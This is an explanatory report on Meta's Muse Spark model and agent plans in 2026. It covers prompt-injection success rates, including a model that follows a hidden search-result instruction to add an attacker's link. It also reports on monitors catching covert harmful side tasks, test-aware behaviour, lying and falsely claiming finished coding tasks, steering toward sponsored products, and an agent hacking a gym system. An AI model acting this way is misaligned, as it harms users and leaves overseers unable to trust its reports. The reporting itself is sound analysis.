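Meta also tested whether the model shares personal details only in tasks that need them. A home address, for example, belongs in a delivery order but not in a message about a team meeting. Over repeated trials, Muse Spark revealed 78% of the test's details at least once where they did not belong, compared with 83% for Claude, 25% for Gemini and 5% for GPT-5.4. This is a worst-case measure, because a single slip counts against a detail however often the model handles it properly. An agent that writes many messages for someone every week would have many chances to slip.

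### Resistance to prompt injection

The prompt injection tests are the most relevant to the agent plan. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking, office work and an online store. The agent gets a legitimate task from the user and an injected instruction to transfer money or leak files. Meta used another language model as the attacker and let it revise its text up to six times. In Search-PI, Meta's own benchmark, the attacks are in web search results. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a separate set of attacks called ART.

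The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, from the safety report by Meta.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, one attempt | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| AgentDojo, five attempts | 33.2% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Search-PI, simple attacks, one attempt | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 27.1% |
| Search-PI, complex attacks, one attempt | 77.3% | 30.7% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
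| ART, one attempt | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| ART, 100 attempts | 66.6% | 32.5% | 21.7% | 45.5% |

Muse Spark was the easiest of the four models to hijack in every row except one. Its rivals may look slightly more resistant than they are, since their companies' own filters could have stopped some attacks before they reached the model. The complex version of Search-PI had only 30 pairs of tasks, so its percentages are rough, but the gap between 11.7% and 0.2% is too large for these limitations to explain.

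Meta described these agent tests as a "forward-looking baseline" because Meta AI could not yet act on people's accounts. This was mostly fair, but Meta AI could already search the web. In one of the search tests, the model correctly identified a drug, then followed a hidden instruction to add a link to the attacker's site. In a chat, such a link does further harm only if the user clicks it.

The results show that the April model was not safe to connect to a mailbox or payment card without other protection. They don't show how a finished agent would perform, because software around the model can block an action even after an attack on the model succeeds. Meta said it was working on detectors for injected instructions and on ways to stop actions before they took effect.

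Another experiment suggests that outside monitoring helps. Researchers told the model to do a job and secretly carry out a second, harmful one. It managed both in 36.2% of runs. The rate fell to 8.8% when another AI model watched its actions and replies, and to below 2% when the monitor could also read the model's reasoning.

### A model that recognized tests

Meta also had Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examine a version from shortly before launch. Apollo found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being tested. Good behavior in such a test is weak evidence of how the model would act in a real inbox.

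Meta investigated and decided that this was no reason to delay the release. It found that awareness went with a change in behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities. That figure is too reassuring, because the model showed no awareness in some of the other 17. Meta compared ten evaluations in detail, so three in ten is probably fairer.

One of the three evaluates whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have enough information. Muse Spark correctly declined 86% of the time when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and 56% of the time otherwise. Meta cautioned that the model's suspicion might not have caused the difference. The questions that look most like tests could also be the ones where missing information is easiest to notice.

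The model's output included suspicions of being tested in 18–20% of samples from public benchmarks but in only 1–2% of samples from Meta's unpublished benchmarks (the report gives two sets of figures). Its training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or Meta's own tests may have looked more realistic. Either way, the unpublished tests are probably a better guide to an agent's behavior. Meta found almost no sign of test awareness when it evaluated chemical and biological knowledge, so its conclusions there are more reliable.

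Apollo also measured how often the model misled people when nothing in the task pushed it to, and found an average rate of 8%. The rate rose to 15% in a test where a sub-agent asked the model to lie on its behalf, and to 30% on impossible programming tasks, where the model claimed it had finished. Apollo warned that evaluation awareness made all these rates hard to interpret. If the model is more honest when it suspects a test, the true rates could be higher. False claims of success would be a serious fault in an agent that works overnight, because its user often sees only the agent's own account of the work.

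## The AI version of Mark Zuckerberg, reported in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, five days after Meta released Muse Spark, the Financial Times reported that the company was building an AI version of Zuckerberg to talk with employees in his place. The story also ran in The Irish Times as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent" to help him with his own work. The two projects are separate, though some later accounts treated them as one.

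### The Zuckerberg character

Four unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Meta was developing photorealistic 3D characters that users could talk with in real time. Three of them said that Meta had recently started prioritizing a Zuckerberg character.

Most other details about that character each come from a single source. One source said that Zuckerberg himself was helping to train and test it, and that it could offer employees conversation and feedback. Meta was training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about company strategy, in the hope that employees would feel more connected to him. One person said that the training would also use his voice and pictures of him, and that influencers and creators might one day get their own characters if the experiment worked.

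Meta did not confirm any of this. Its only comment in the story was about a skills exercise for product managers. Two days later, ARY News' *Mark Zuckerberg creates AI clone of himself to interact with Meta staff* (2026) noted that neither the company nor Zuckerberg had commented on the report. The headline's "creates" overstates the progress, since the Financial Times described the work as at an early stage.

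The story doesn't explain what "trained" means. Developers can train a model further on a person's words or just put those words in its prompt. Either way, Zuckerberg could safely include only strategy he was willing to share with the whole staff, because employees would probably find ways to get the character to repeat it.

The main technical obstacle was computing power. A character like this has to understand a spoken question, work out an answer, speak it in the right voice and animate a matching face, all quickly enough to avoid long pauses. The sources said Meta was finding it hard to do this for large numbers of users. It had bought two voice companies, PlayAI and WaveForms, in 2025. A trial among employees would need far less computing power than a public release, which may be one reason to start with them.

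Meta had tried AI characters before, with poor results. In September 2023 it launched chatbots with personalities based on celebrities who had licensed their likenesses, such as Snoop Dogg. It dropped them the following summer because few people used them, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta then opened AI Studio, where users could make characters and creators could make AI versions of themselves to chat with fans. Some users made overtly sexual characters, which raised concerns about child safety, and in January 2026 Meta restricted teenagers' access. The possible extension to creators would therefore add a realistic face and voice to something Meta already offered.

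### The CEO agent

As the sources described it, the Zuckerberg character would talk to people but not carry out tasks for them. The CEO agent is much closer to the personal agent that Zuckerberg announced on 29 April. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, reported that he wanted everyone inside and outside Meta to have a personal agent eventually and was starting with himself.

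One person familiar with the project told the Journal that the agent was still in development but was already getting Zuckerberg answers that he would otherwise have had to seek through layers of staff. That is the only task anyone has described. Meta did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the agent (Zillman, 2026, *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*).

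| | Zuckerberg character | CEO agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employees | Zuckerberg |
| Purpose | To talk with staff and give them feedback in his place | To help him do his job, for example by finding information quickly |
| Data | His image, voice, mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy | Not reported; presumably internal company information |
| Sources | Four people on the wider project, three on the priority given to it, one on most details | One person |
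| Latest reported status | In development | In use |

Little has come out since April, as the last row shows. In September, Northwestern University professors Ottino and Uzzi (2026) discussed an August Reuters investigation in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* and wrote that Zuckerberg had been using the CEO agent. *AI CEO Clones Are Here*, an undated article from the human resources association SHRM, still describes the character as in development, and Meta does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

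### How Zuckerberg spent five to ten hours a week

One source told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg spent five to ten hours a week coding on AI projects at Meta and sitting in on technical reviews. The story doesn't connect those hours to the character, but other accounts commonly make that mistake. Marketing Edge, for example, wrote that the hours included Zuckerberg training digital replicas of himself. Knobloch, in *Meta developing AI version of Mark Zuckerberg*, repeated the figure correctly.

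Fox News' *Meta reportedly building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* made a similar mistake by applying the phrase "increasingly hands-on" to training the characters. The Financial Times had used the phrase to describe Zuckerberg's oversight of Meta's AI work in general. The mistake is easy to make because the same story also said he was personally involved in training and testing the character. Nobody has reported how long he spent on that.

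Even without the clone, the figure suggests he was unusually involved for a chief executive. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in four countries, in which nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% did not use it at all.

### Would employees trust it?

Most of the criticism came from people who study or advise on management, none of whom had seen the product. Henry Ajder, a deepfake consultant who advises the UK Home Office, said that an AI chief executive would seem unnatural and make employees uncomfortable, and he worried about its effect on company culture. ARY News attributes his remarks to the Financial Times, but the story of 13 April does not contain them. Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs at the AI video company Synthesia, said that being able to replace yourself with AI was not a reason to do it. Synthesia works with similar technology,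 so his doubts probably do not come from a general dislike of it.

In HR Brew's *Meta is deploying an AI Mark Zuckerberg to communicate with employees* (2026), the leadership author Grayson Riegel objected in particular to the character's realism. She said that making it look and sound like Zuckerberg suggested that Meta wanted employees to become emotionally attached to it, which she called "concerning and dangerous". She thought engagement required deep conversation and emotional connection, which the character could not offer.

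The AI version could also weaken employees' trust in Zuckerberg himself. Quartz argued that workers believe an AI manager only because they trust the person behind it, and that they may stop trusting both once the bot says something the real boss never would. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 15% of Americans said they would be willing to work directly under an AI supervisor. The poll is only loosely relevant, because employees would still have human managers and the Financial Times' source described a character for conversation and feedback, not supervision.

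Accountability seems a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer describes a planned feature to the character, and it advises her to drop it. She can't tell whether Zuckerberg would agree, but it is awkward to ignore something that looks and sounds like him. If dropping the feature turns out to be a mistake, Zuckerberg can truthfully say he never told her to. An opinion piece in City AM warned that AI chief executives would lead to inconsistent decisions and duplicated work. Limiting the character to things Zuckerberg has already said would reduce the risk but not remove it. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) pointed out that a chatbot trained on one person's material might make fewer errors but could still invent things.

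The best defence of the idea came from Jochen Menges, a professor of leadership at Zurich and Cambridge. In the University of Zurich's *Will Your next boss be an avatar?*, he said it addressed a real problem, because senior leaders "just don't scale" and employees often lack access to their strategy and direction. A rough calculation supports his point about scale. Meta had about 79,000 employees in April, so giving each of them ten minutes a year would take Zuckerberg about 13,000 hours, and a year has only 8,760.

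But this is mainly an argument for giving employees a good way to look up what Zuckerberg thinks. A plain chat assistant that quoted and linked to his memos could do that, and nobody would mistake its answers for his. Meta's case for the lifelike face and voice has to rest on the feeling of connection, which critics doubted most. In *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, Carr also questioned the timing, asking what message the character would send to staff when Meta was about to cut thousands of jobs.

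Ottino and Uzzi raised a different objection to the CEO agent. They distinguish "coordination friction", such as scheduling and approvals, from "cognitive friction", which comes from people who disagree. They think AI can usefully remove much of the first. But the layers of staff that slow down an answer also include people who might question the premise, or remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago. An agent that learns from its user's earlier questions may return a more polished version of what the user already believes. They recommend that an agent look for contrary evidence and argue against its user. This is a plausible concern for any chief executive, though the professors offer no evidence that Zuckerberg's agent has affected a decision. He could also use it to get past managers who filter out bad news.

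### The "Dara AI" at Uber

Several reports compared the character with "Dara AI" at Uber. Dara Khosrowshahi, the company's chief executive, said on a podcast that some teams had built it and practised their presentations on it before giving them to him. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the slides had been "beautifully honed" by the time he saw them.

The Uber case is only partly comparable. Uber's employees built their version, and Khosrowshahi heard about it from a member of his team, while Meta's character came from the top of the company. Uber's employees also used theirs before meeting Khosrowshahi, who could correct anything it got wrong. Meta's character would talk to employees who might never meet Zuckerberg. The Dara AI could still do some harm if teams learned to present only what the model predicted their boss would like. Ottino and Uzzi raise a similar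 worry about Zuckerberg's agent.

Other executives have used AI doubles mostly to speak to audiences. The heads of Klarna and Zoom had theirs present parts of their companies' financial results, and Zoom's Eric Yuan took the questions himself. Meta's character was supposed to answer employees freely, which is much riskier than reading an approved script because it could commit Zuckerberg to something unexpected.

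### Agents for Meta's own staff

Both projects were part of a wider effort to get Meta's employees to use AI. The Journal reported in March that AI use had become a factor in performance reviews. Employees said the company encouraged them to attend AI tutorials several times a week, join frequent hackathons and build their own tools. According to Zillman, Meta was also reportedly among the companies that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Such a ranking is a poor measure of useful work because anyone can rise in it by running an agent on a pointless task.

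Some of the tools already resembled the agents Zuckerberg would soon describe to investors. My Claw was a personal agent that ran on an employee's computer and could read chats, email and work files, according to CTech. It could also contact colleagues, or their agents, on the employee's behalf. An employee built another tool, Second Brain, on Anthropic's Claude to search project documents and answer questions about them, and called it an "AI chief of staff". Staff also used Manus, and some employees' agents exchanged messages in a group on the internal message board.

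The Financial Times also reported in April that Meta was encouraging employees to use tools from OpenClaw and to design agents to automate their tasks. This seems to conflict with the earlier report that Meta executives had forbidden OpenClaw on work machines. The policy may have changed, or Meta may have allowed only versions it had adapted. In either case, agents with access to work files could cause more incidents like the unapproved forum post in March.

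Meta also invited product managers to take a "skills baseline exercise". It included a technical system design test and a session of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI model writes it. Some staff feared that Meta would use the results in deciding job cuts. Meta said the exercise was optional and meant to show where product managers needed more training.

The staff had reason to be suspicious, whatever the purpose of this exercise. In January Zuckerberg and his top executives had drawn up Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan for AI agents, supervised by smaller human teams, to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), revealed the details in August. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviews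 with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

Meta carried out part of the plan. In May it told employees that it would move 7,000 of them to new AI work, alongside layoffs, and that many departments could now operate with fewer managers and smaller teams, according to The Star's *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Two of the units receiving staff, Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator, were responsible for creating agents, ITPro's *Internal memo suggests Meta will lay off 10% of its employees* reported. But Zuckerberg dropped the plan's second stage, due in November. Employees were in open revolt by then, and internal data suggested that agents were not raising productivity as much as executives had hoped. Meta later described Project OT as a scenario-planning exercise, according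 to Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans*.

In Ottino and Uzzi's slightly fuller account of the disappointing data, employees were writing much more code with AI, but it was not clear that users were getting correspondingly more or better products. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, so faster coding can leave more code waiting to be reviewed and tested. In March, Zillman had written that Meta's push for AI "seems to be working", citing the hackathons and the spread of personal agents. Those were signs that employees were using the tools, which is easier to achieve than getting more done with them.

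In June, Zuckerberg said that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul, which was expected to affect about 20% of its employees (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*). By early July, he was saying that agents were not progressing as fast as he had hoped (Wheatley, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*). The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* quoted a statement that Meta's bets on agents "haven't come to fruition yet".

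## What Meta said about agents on the call of 29 April 2026

Zuckerberg was much more optimistic on 29 April, when he and Susan Li presented Meta's first-quarter results to investors. They read prepared remarks and then took questions from nine analysts. The official transcript, Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), covers both. The prepared remarks better show what Meta had decided to tell investors, but most of the detail about agents is in the answers. The usual legal warning that actual results might differ materially from forecasts applied to the whole call.

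### Two agents and an "ecosystem"

In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg said Meta was already building both agents. The personal agent was to help people achieve "the diverse goals in their lives". The business agent was to help entrepreneurs and companies grow, reach new customers and serve existing ones, using Meta's tools "and others". He didn't say which other tools he meant.

Meta was already testing an early version of the business agent, in the form of "business AIs" that talked with customers in its messaging apps. Zuckerberg gave no test results or user numbers for the personal agent. He said that before Muse Spark, Meta's product team had built prototypes on its older models or on other companies' models, but that the team could now build products on Meta's own model and release them widely.

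Li mentioned two other tools that are easy to confuse with the business agent. The Meta AI business assistant helps advertisers with their campaigns and account problems. Meta had also just begun an open test of "connectors", which let advertisers link their ad accounts to an outside AI agent they already use, so that the agent can manage their advertising on Meta's apps.

Zuckerberg said in a later answer that the personal agent, besides working day and night, would check back with its user when it had questions. If someone wanted to run a marathon, an assistant would write a training plan when she asked for one. The agent Zuckerberg described would presumably track her runs, move a session when her calendar filled up, and ask her before paying to enter a race. He also wanted the agent to run on Meta's glasses, where it could help people remember things during the day.

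Zuckerberg said that the personal and business agents "will work together to form an ecosystem", and he predicted a massive increase in entrepreneurship. Li spoke more cautiously about agents interacting in what Meta hoped would be a thriving marketplace, and said this was further off than improvements to ads and feeds.

Neither of them explained how it would work. In a simple case, a buyer's agent might ask a shop's agent whether the shop has a pair of boots in her size and can deliver them by Friday. The shop's agent would offer a price, and the buyer would approve it. Meta would run both agents and might take a commission. If the shop's agent had access to the buyer's limit of $150, it would have no reason to offer the boots for $120. Meta would need a strict rule about what the two agents could learn about each other, and nobody mentioned one on the call.

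### OpenClaw and the mother test

Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked how OpenClaw and some friendlier rivals were changing Meta's plans for agents. Zuckerberg said they gave "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible but were still "pretty rough systems". He complained about the setup, which for OpenClaw meant installing a computer at home, opening a terminal and configuring various things. He guessed that hundreds of thousands of people, or perhaps a few million, could do that, whereas Meta wanted to reach billions. He said Meta's version would be more polished and easier to use, with the infrastructure already in place, and would "just work".

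His guess is plausible, given the estimated 2.3 million downloads of OpenClaw in January. It also shows how far Meta had to go, since two billion users is a thousand times two million.

Security researchers had more serious complaints about OpenClaw than Zuckerberg did. Neither he nor Li mentioned malicious skills, prompt injection or the emails an agent had deleted from the inbox of Meta's alignment director. Making an agent easier to install can make these problems worse, because having to use a terminal deters many of the people least likely to notice that something is wrong. But a company that runs the agent on its own computers can build in protections that a beginner would not set up at home.

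Zuckerberg had mentioned his mother in an earlier answer, when Justin Post of Bank of America asked how quickly new products would follow Muse Spark. He said that there were many agents around but not many he would want to give her, and that he cared more about reaching that quality than about launching in a particular week. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents* put this remark directly before a quotation from the OpenClaw answer, which makes it look like a judgment of OpenClaw. He was explaining why he wouldn't give a date, though OpenClaw would surely not have met his standard either.

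The test is good in some ways, because it's based on a user who can't fix the agent when it breaks. But only Zuckerberg can say whether an agent passes. It would be more useful to give the agent to a few hundred beginners and count how many of their tasks it finished and how often it did something they didn't want. Meta didn't give investors any measure like this.

### No dates, and three milestones

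Zuckerberg told Post that another reason for not naming dates was that he didn't want to share sensitive information with competitors. Ron Josey of Citigroup then asked whether the personal agent was a short-, medium- or long-term goal. Zuckerberg replied that there would be "short-term versions", and that the models behind them would keep improving for a very long time. He came closest to promising a 2026 release when he said that the year would be "a key period" for establishing agents as the way people use AI.

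Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what Zuckerberg was watching to make sure that Meta would earn a good return on its investment. He named three milestones:

1. The technology is good enough for a great product.
2. The number of people using the product grows.
3. The product makes money, and Meta then raises profits by making it more efficient.

He applied the same sequence to agents in his answer about OpenClaw. Meta would build a version that worked, get hundreds of millions and then billions of its existing users to use it, and then earn money from it while bringing down the cost. He didn't say when this should happen, and he said that Meta didn't have a very precise plan for how each product would grow from month to month.

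Because revenue comes last in the sequence, an agent could earn nothing for years and still be on track. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had always built its products in this order. But waiting for billions of users before charging them would cost Meta much more this time, because an agent has to run a language model many times for each task, while an extra user of a photo-sharing app costs very little to serve. Li acknowledged that Meta had kept underestimating how much computing it needed.

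According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*, the slow progress that Zuckerberg admitted to employees in July went back "at least the last four months", which includes the April call. He was talking about Meta's internal reorganization, so he may have meant mainly agents that do employees' work.

### Commissions and a premium version

Li expected clear ways to make money from the personal agent over time, but she presented commissions and a premium version only as things investors could "imagine". Zuckerberg thought people would pay a lot for versions that used more computing. Business AIs were free for most businesses, though Li expected Meta to eventually find a way to charge for them. Neither Li nor Zuckerberg mentioned a price or a launch date.

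The choice between commissions and subscriptions affects how far a user can trust the agent. Suppose one hotel costs $180 a night and pays Meta no commission, while a similar one costs $210 and pays 10%. Under commissions, Meta earns $21 a night only if the agent books the more expensive room. A subscriber pays Meta the same amount whichever room the agent books, so Meta has less reason to favor the more expensive one.

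Experiments suggest that language models often act on this kind of incentive when a company tells them about it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They told each model it was a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500–700 on a similar schedule. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%.

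The average fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This remedy works well in a chat, where the user can read the table before choosing. It would help less with an agent that books things overnight, unless the agent had to show the comparison before paying.

In another experiment, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they didn't make the sponsorship clear. None of the twelve models came from Meta, and Meta never said it would give its agent such instructions. The results show how easily a company could do this, and how hard it might be for users to notice.

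Even an accurate, balanced answer can lead the user towards whatever earns the company money, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out. Checking the agent's facts wouldn't reveal this, so an outside auditor would have to compare what the agent chose with what it could have chosen.

However, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI services that sell both ads and subscriptions, finds that ad revenue can make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service if subscriptions were the only income. This is a good argument for advertising in Meta's plan, because many of the billions of people it wants to reach could not afford a subscription. Limits on advertising reduce commercial interference, but they also reduce the money available for the free service.

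### Inferring people's goals in feeds and ads

Zuckerberg also planned to use Muse Spark and later models in the systems that choose posts and ads. He said that Meta's apps mostly helped people connect with others, learn about the world and be entertained, and that Meta wanted to understand many more of people's goals.

Meta's ranking systems learn from long records of what each person has watched, liked or skipped. In the first quarter, Meta doubled the length of the records it used to train Instagram's systems and described each interaction in more detail. Li said ranking improvements had increased the time people spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by 10%.

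Zuckerberg expected language models to add a "first-principles understanding" of each person's interests and of each post. For example, the current system might show more shoe videos to someone who watches several videos about running shoes and one about knee pain. A system that inferred that this person was trying to run again after an injury could show rehabilitation exercises. Zuckerberg said Meta would also create content for individual people to help them achieve their goals.

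Li said that Meta would test the designs in 2026 and use them on a larger scale in later years. Cost and speed were the main obstacles. Meta's systems have to find the right ad within milliseconds, so Meta previously used its largest ad models only to train the smaller ones that chose the ads. In late 2025 it introduced a system that can use a model with about a trillion parameters and still respond in under a second. The system reserves the most expensive computing for people who seem likely to "convert", meaning to buy something or take another action the advertiser wants. Extending it to purchases and other actions outside Meta's apps raised conversion rates by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

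Knowledge of a person's goals could be useful both to her agent and to advertisers, whose interests may conflict with hers. If she tells her agent that she wants to spend less on clothes, the agent can help her stick to a budget. In an ad system, the same information would mark her as someone who finds clothes hard to resist. Meta reports improvements to its feeds in time spent and improvements to its ads in conversions, and a user may want less of both.

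*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a service designed around ad revenue and keeping users cannot also be a trusted agent for them. In one example, a service shows more videos to a student who would benefit most from studying. The paper proposes an agent that the user controls and that works across platforms. "Cannot" seems too strong, since a company could keep its agent's data away from its ad business and let outsiders check, though users would have good reason to ask for proof.

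Meta already used conversations with its AI for advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, it would use what people in most regions said to its AI features to help choose the posts and ads they saw. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects to show people ads, though it didn't say the same about recommended posts. EPIC, an American privacy organization, asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice. EPIC objected that Meta had launched its AI features in September 2023 but hadn't said until October 2025 that it would use people's chats for this.

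Nobody on the April call said whether the personal agent's data would go to the ad business. In his August letter, Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a person's information. He also wrote that Meta defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours". An agent that chose the $210 hotel for the commission would not meet that standard.

### Models that improve themselves

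Sandler also asked whether Meta's lab would stick to consumer products or follow its rivals into writing code and recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system designs a better one. Zuckerberg said that the lab had two main goals, agents and self-improvement, and that good agents depended on self-improvement. He argued that a company needs a leading model to make a leading product. Models could still learn from people, he said, but would at some point have to improve themselves, and any lab whose models couldn't would fall behind. He called this "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete.

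He gave no evidence for when models would stop learning enough from people. Meta's models were still relying heavily on people to learn from. In leaked audio from the next day, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta was recording what they did in Gmail, chat and programming software because AI "learns from watching really smart people do things", according to eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*.

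*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists several very different things that "self-improvement" can mean. In ordinary training, a model's weights change to fit its data. A model can also write its own practice problems or grade its own answers, and leading labs already use techniques of this kind. The most extreme version is a system that redesigns itself completely, which the paper described as still theoretical. Zuckerberg didn't say how much of this he meant, so it would be hard to tell whether Meta had succeeded.

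Zuckerberg thought people too often confused self-improvement with coding. He called coding "one ingredient" and said Meta was working on all the others, but didn't name them. He wasn't against selling coding tools or access to Meta's models, but neither was his main focus. Weston and Foerster agree that improving AI takes much more than coding. It also involves choosing problems, designing experiments and working out why something failed. The distinction is sound, but it was also convenient for Zuckerberg because Muse Spark was behind its rivals at coding.

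Weston and Foerster worked at FAIR, Meta's research group, but they disagreed with Zuckerberg's main point. They called the goal of autonomous self-improvement "misguided" because they thought it was neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence. They wanted labs to build AI that does research with people, who could steer the work at each step. Their paper argues for this position but doesn't test it.

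Zuckerberg went further in August, writing that a lab would fall behind unless it let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing towards improving itself, and that an AI doing this was by definition pursuing its own goals. His safeguard was to have people direct the large majority of computing. That might not be enough if an AI learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of power, which was his own example. With 10% of the computing, such an AI would outweigh the other 90% by about eleven to one (0.1 × 100 ÷ 0.9), unless people's agents got the same improvements. He hoped that several labs would reach this point at about the same time and keep each other in check, but he didn't explain how anyone could ensure this.

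### Empowering people or replacing them

Zuckerberg told investors he often heard that AI would replace people. He thought it would "amplify people's ability to do what you want", and that people would become more important. In his last answer, he returned to the contrast he had drawn with centralized AI in his 2025 letter. He said some people wanted to cure diseases, and many wanted something more personal, such as finding the right shirt for a daughter. He said he didn't hear other labs talking about building an AI that was really good at shopping.

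eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Spending Spree Puts Meta Jobs Under Pressure* quotes him as saying on the call that "AI isn't going to replace people". Those words are not in Meta's transcript. What he actually said was a general prediction, and it didn't rule out job losses.

Amplifying some workers can also mean replacing others. In the same remarks, Zuckerberg praised projects in which one or two people built in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. A company can respond by building more or by employing fewer people. Li said Meta preferred to build more, but six days earlier it had announced it would cut 10% of its staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). The day after the call, Zuckerberg told employees that the cuts were needed because computing cost so much, The Next Web reported in *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees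 the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*.

He argued this more fully in the August letter, saying that computing will always be limited, so people will use it for whatever is most valuable, and that inventing new things could be worth more than automating existing jobs. This is possible, but the letter also says that Meta will sell extra computing by auction. That may not lead to the future Zuckerberg wants, because a company that wants to automate its accounts department could easily outbid a student with an idea for an invention.

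In July, Meta also took the message to the public with an advertising campaign saying that the company was "betting on people" (Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). The August letter drew more direct criticism from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment", because nobody could control something far more capable than themselves. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and he wanted governments to help pause advanced AI development.

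Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its AI systems, and he wanted as much competition as possible. Lane's objection is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument, which depends on many different agents keeping each other in check. Billions of agents running on one company's model and computers would share the same faults, and that company could change them all at once.

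An agent that faithfully serves its user can harm other people. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* gives the example of an Australian man whose agent, asked to sign him up for gym classes, hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's places. Zuckerberg's letter allows for "legal and safety boundaries", which would presumably cover this case. Setting those boundaries is easier than building an agent that keeps to them when nobody is watching.

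### What investors could check later

Several statements from the call were specific enough to compare with what Meta did afterwards:

- Meta was building a personal agent, and 2026 would be a key year for agents. A public release by the end of December would support this.
- People would be able to use the agent without installing or configuring anything difficult.
- The agent would keep working on a person's goals by itself and check back when it had questions.
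- Meta would offer business AIs in more countries between April and June.
- Personal and business agents would deal directly with each other. Li said that this was further off.
- Hundreds of millions of people, and then billions, would use the agents. Zuckerberg set no date for either.
- Meta would eventually charge for business AIs, and might earn commissions or subscription fees from the personal agent.
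- Meta would test new recommendation systems based on language models in 2026 and expand them in later years.

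## What Meta said about spending and jobs on the same call

Zuckerberg and Li were vague about when Meta's agents would launch and what people would pay for them, but much more exact about Meta's costs, which a listed company has to report.

### The first quarter of 2026

Meta could afford to spend heavily. On the day of the call, Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, up 33% from a year earlier, and operating income (profit before interest and tax) of $22.9 billion.

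Net income rose 61% to $26.8 billion, but $8.03 billion of that was a one-off tax benefit. New US Treasury guidance had let Meta reverse part of a large tax charge from 2025. Without the benefit, net income would have risen about 13% to $18.7 billion.

Capital expenditure was $19.8 billion. Meta's operations brought in $32.2 billion in cash, which left free cash flow of $12.4 billion. Meta bought back no shares that quarter, compared with $12.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

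The construction had not yet reduced profit much. Depreciation, the part of the cost of earlier purchases that Meta charges against profit each quarter, was $6.0 billion, less than a third of what Meta spent on new assets in the same three months. The costs not yet charged would reduce profits in later years.

### Why the forecast for 2026 rose

In January Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026. On 29 April it raised the forecast to $125–145 billion, which is 73% to 101% more than the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025.

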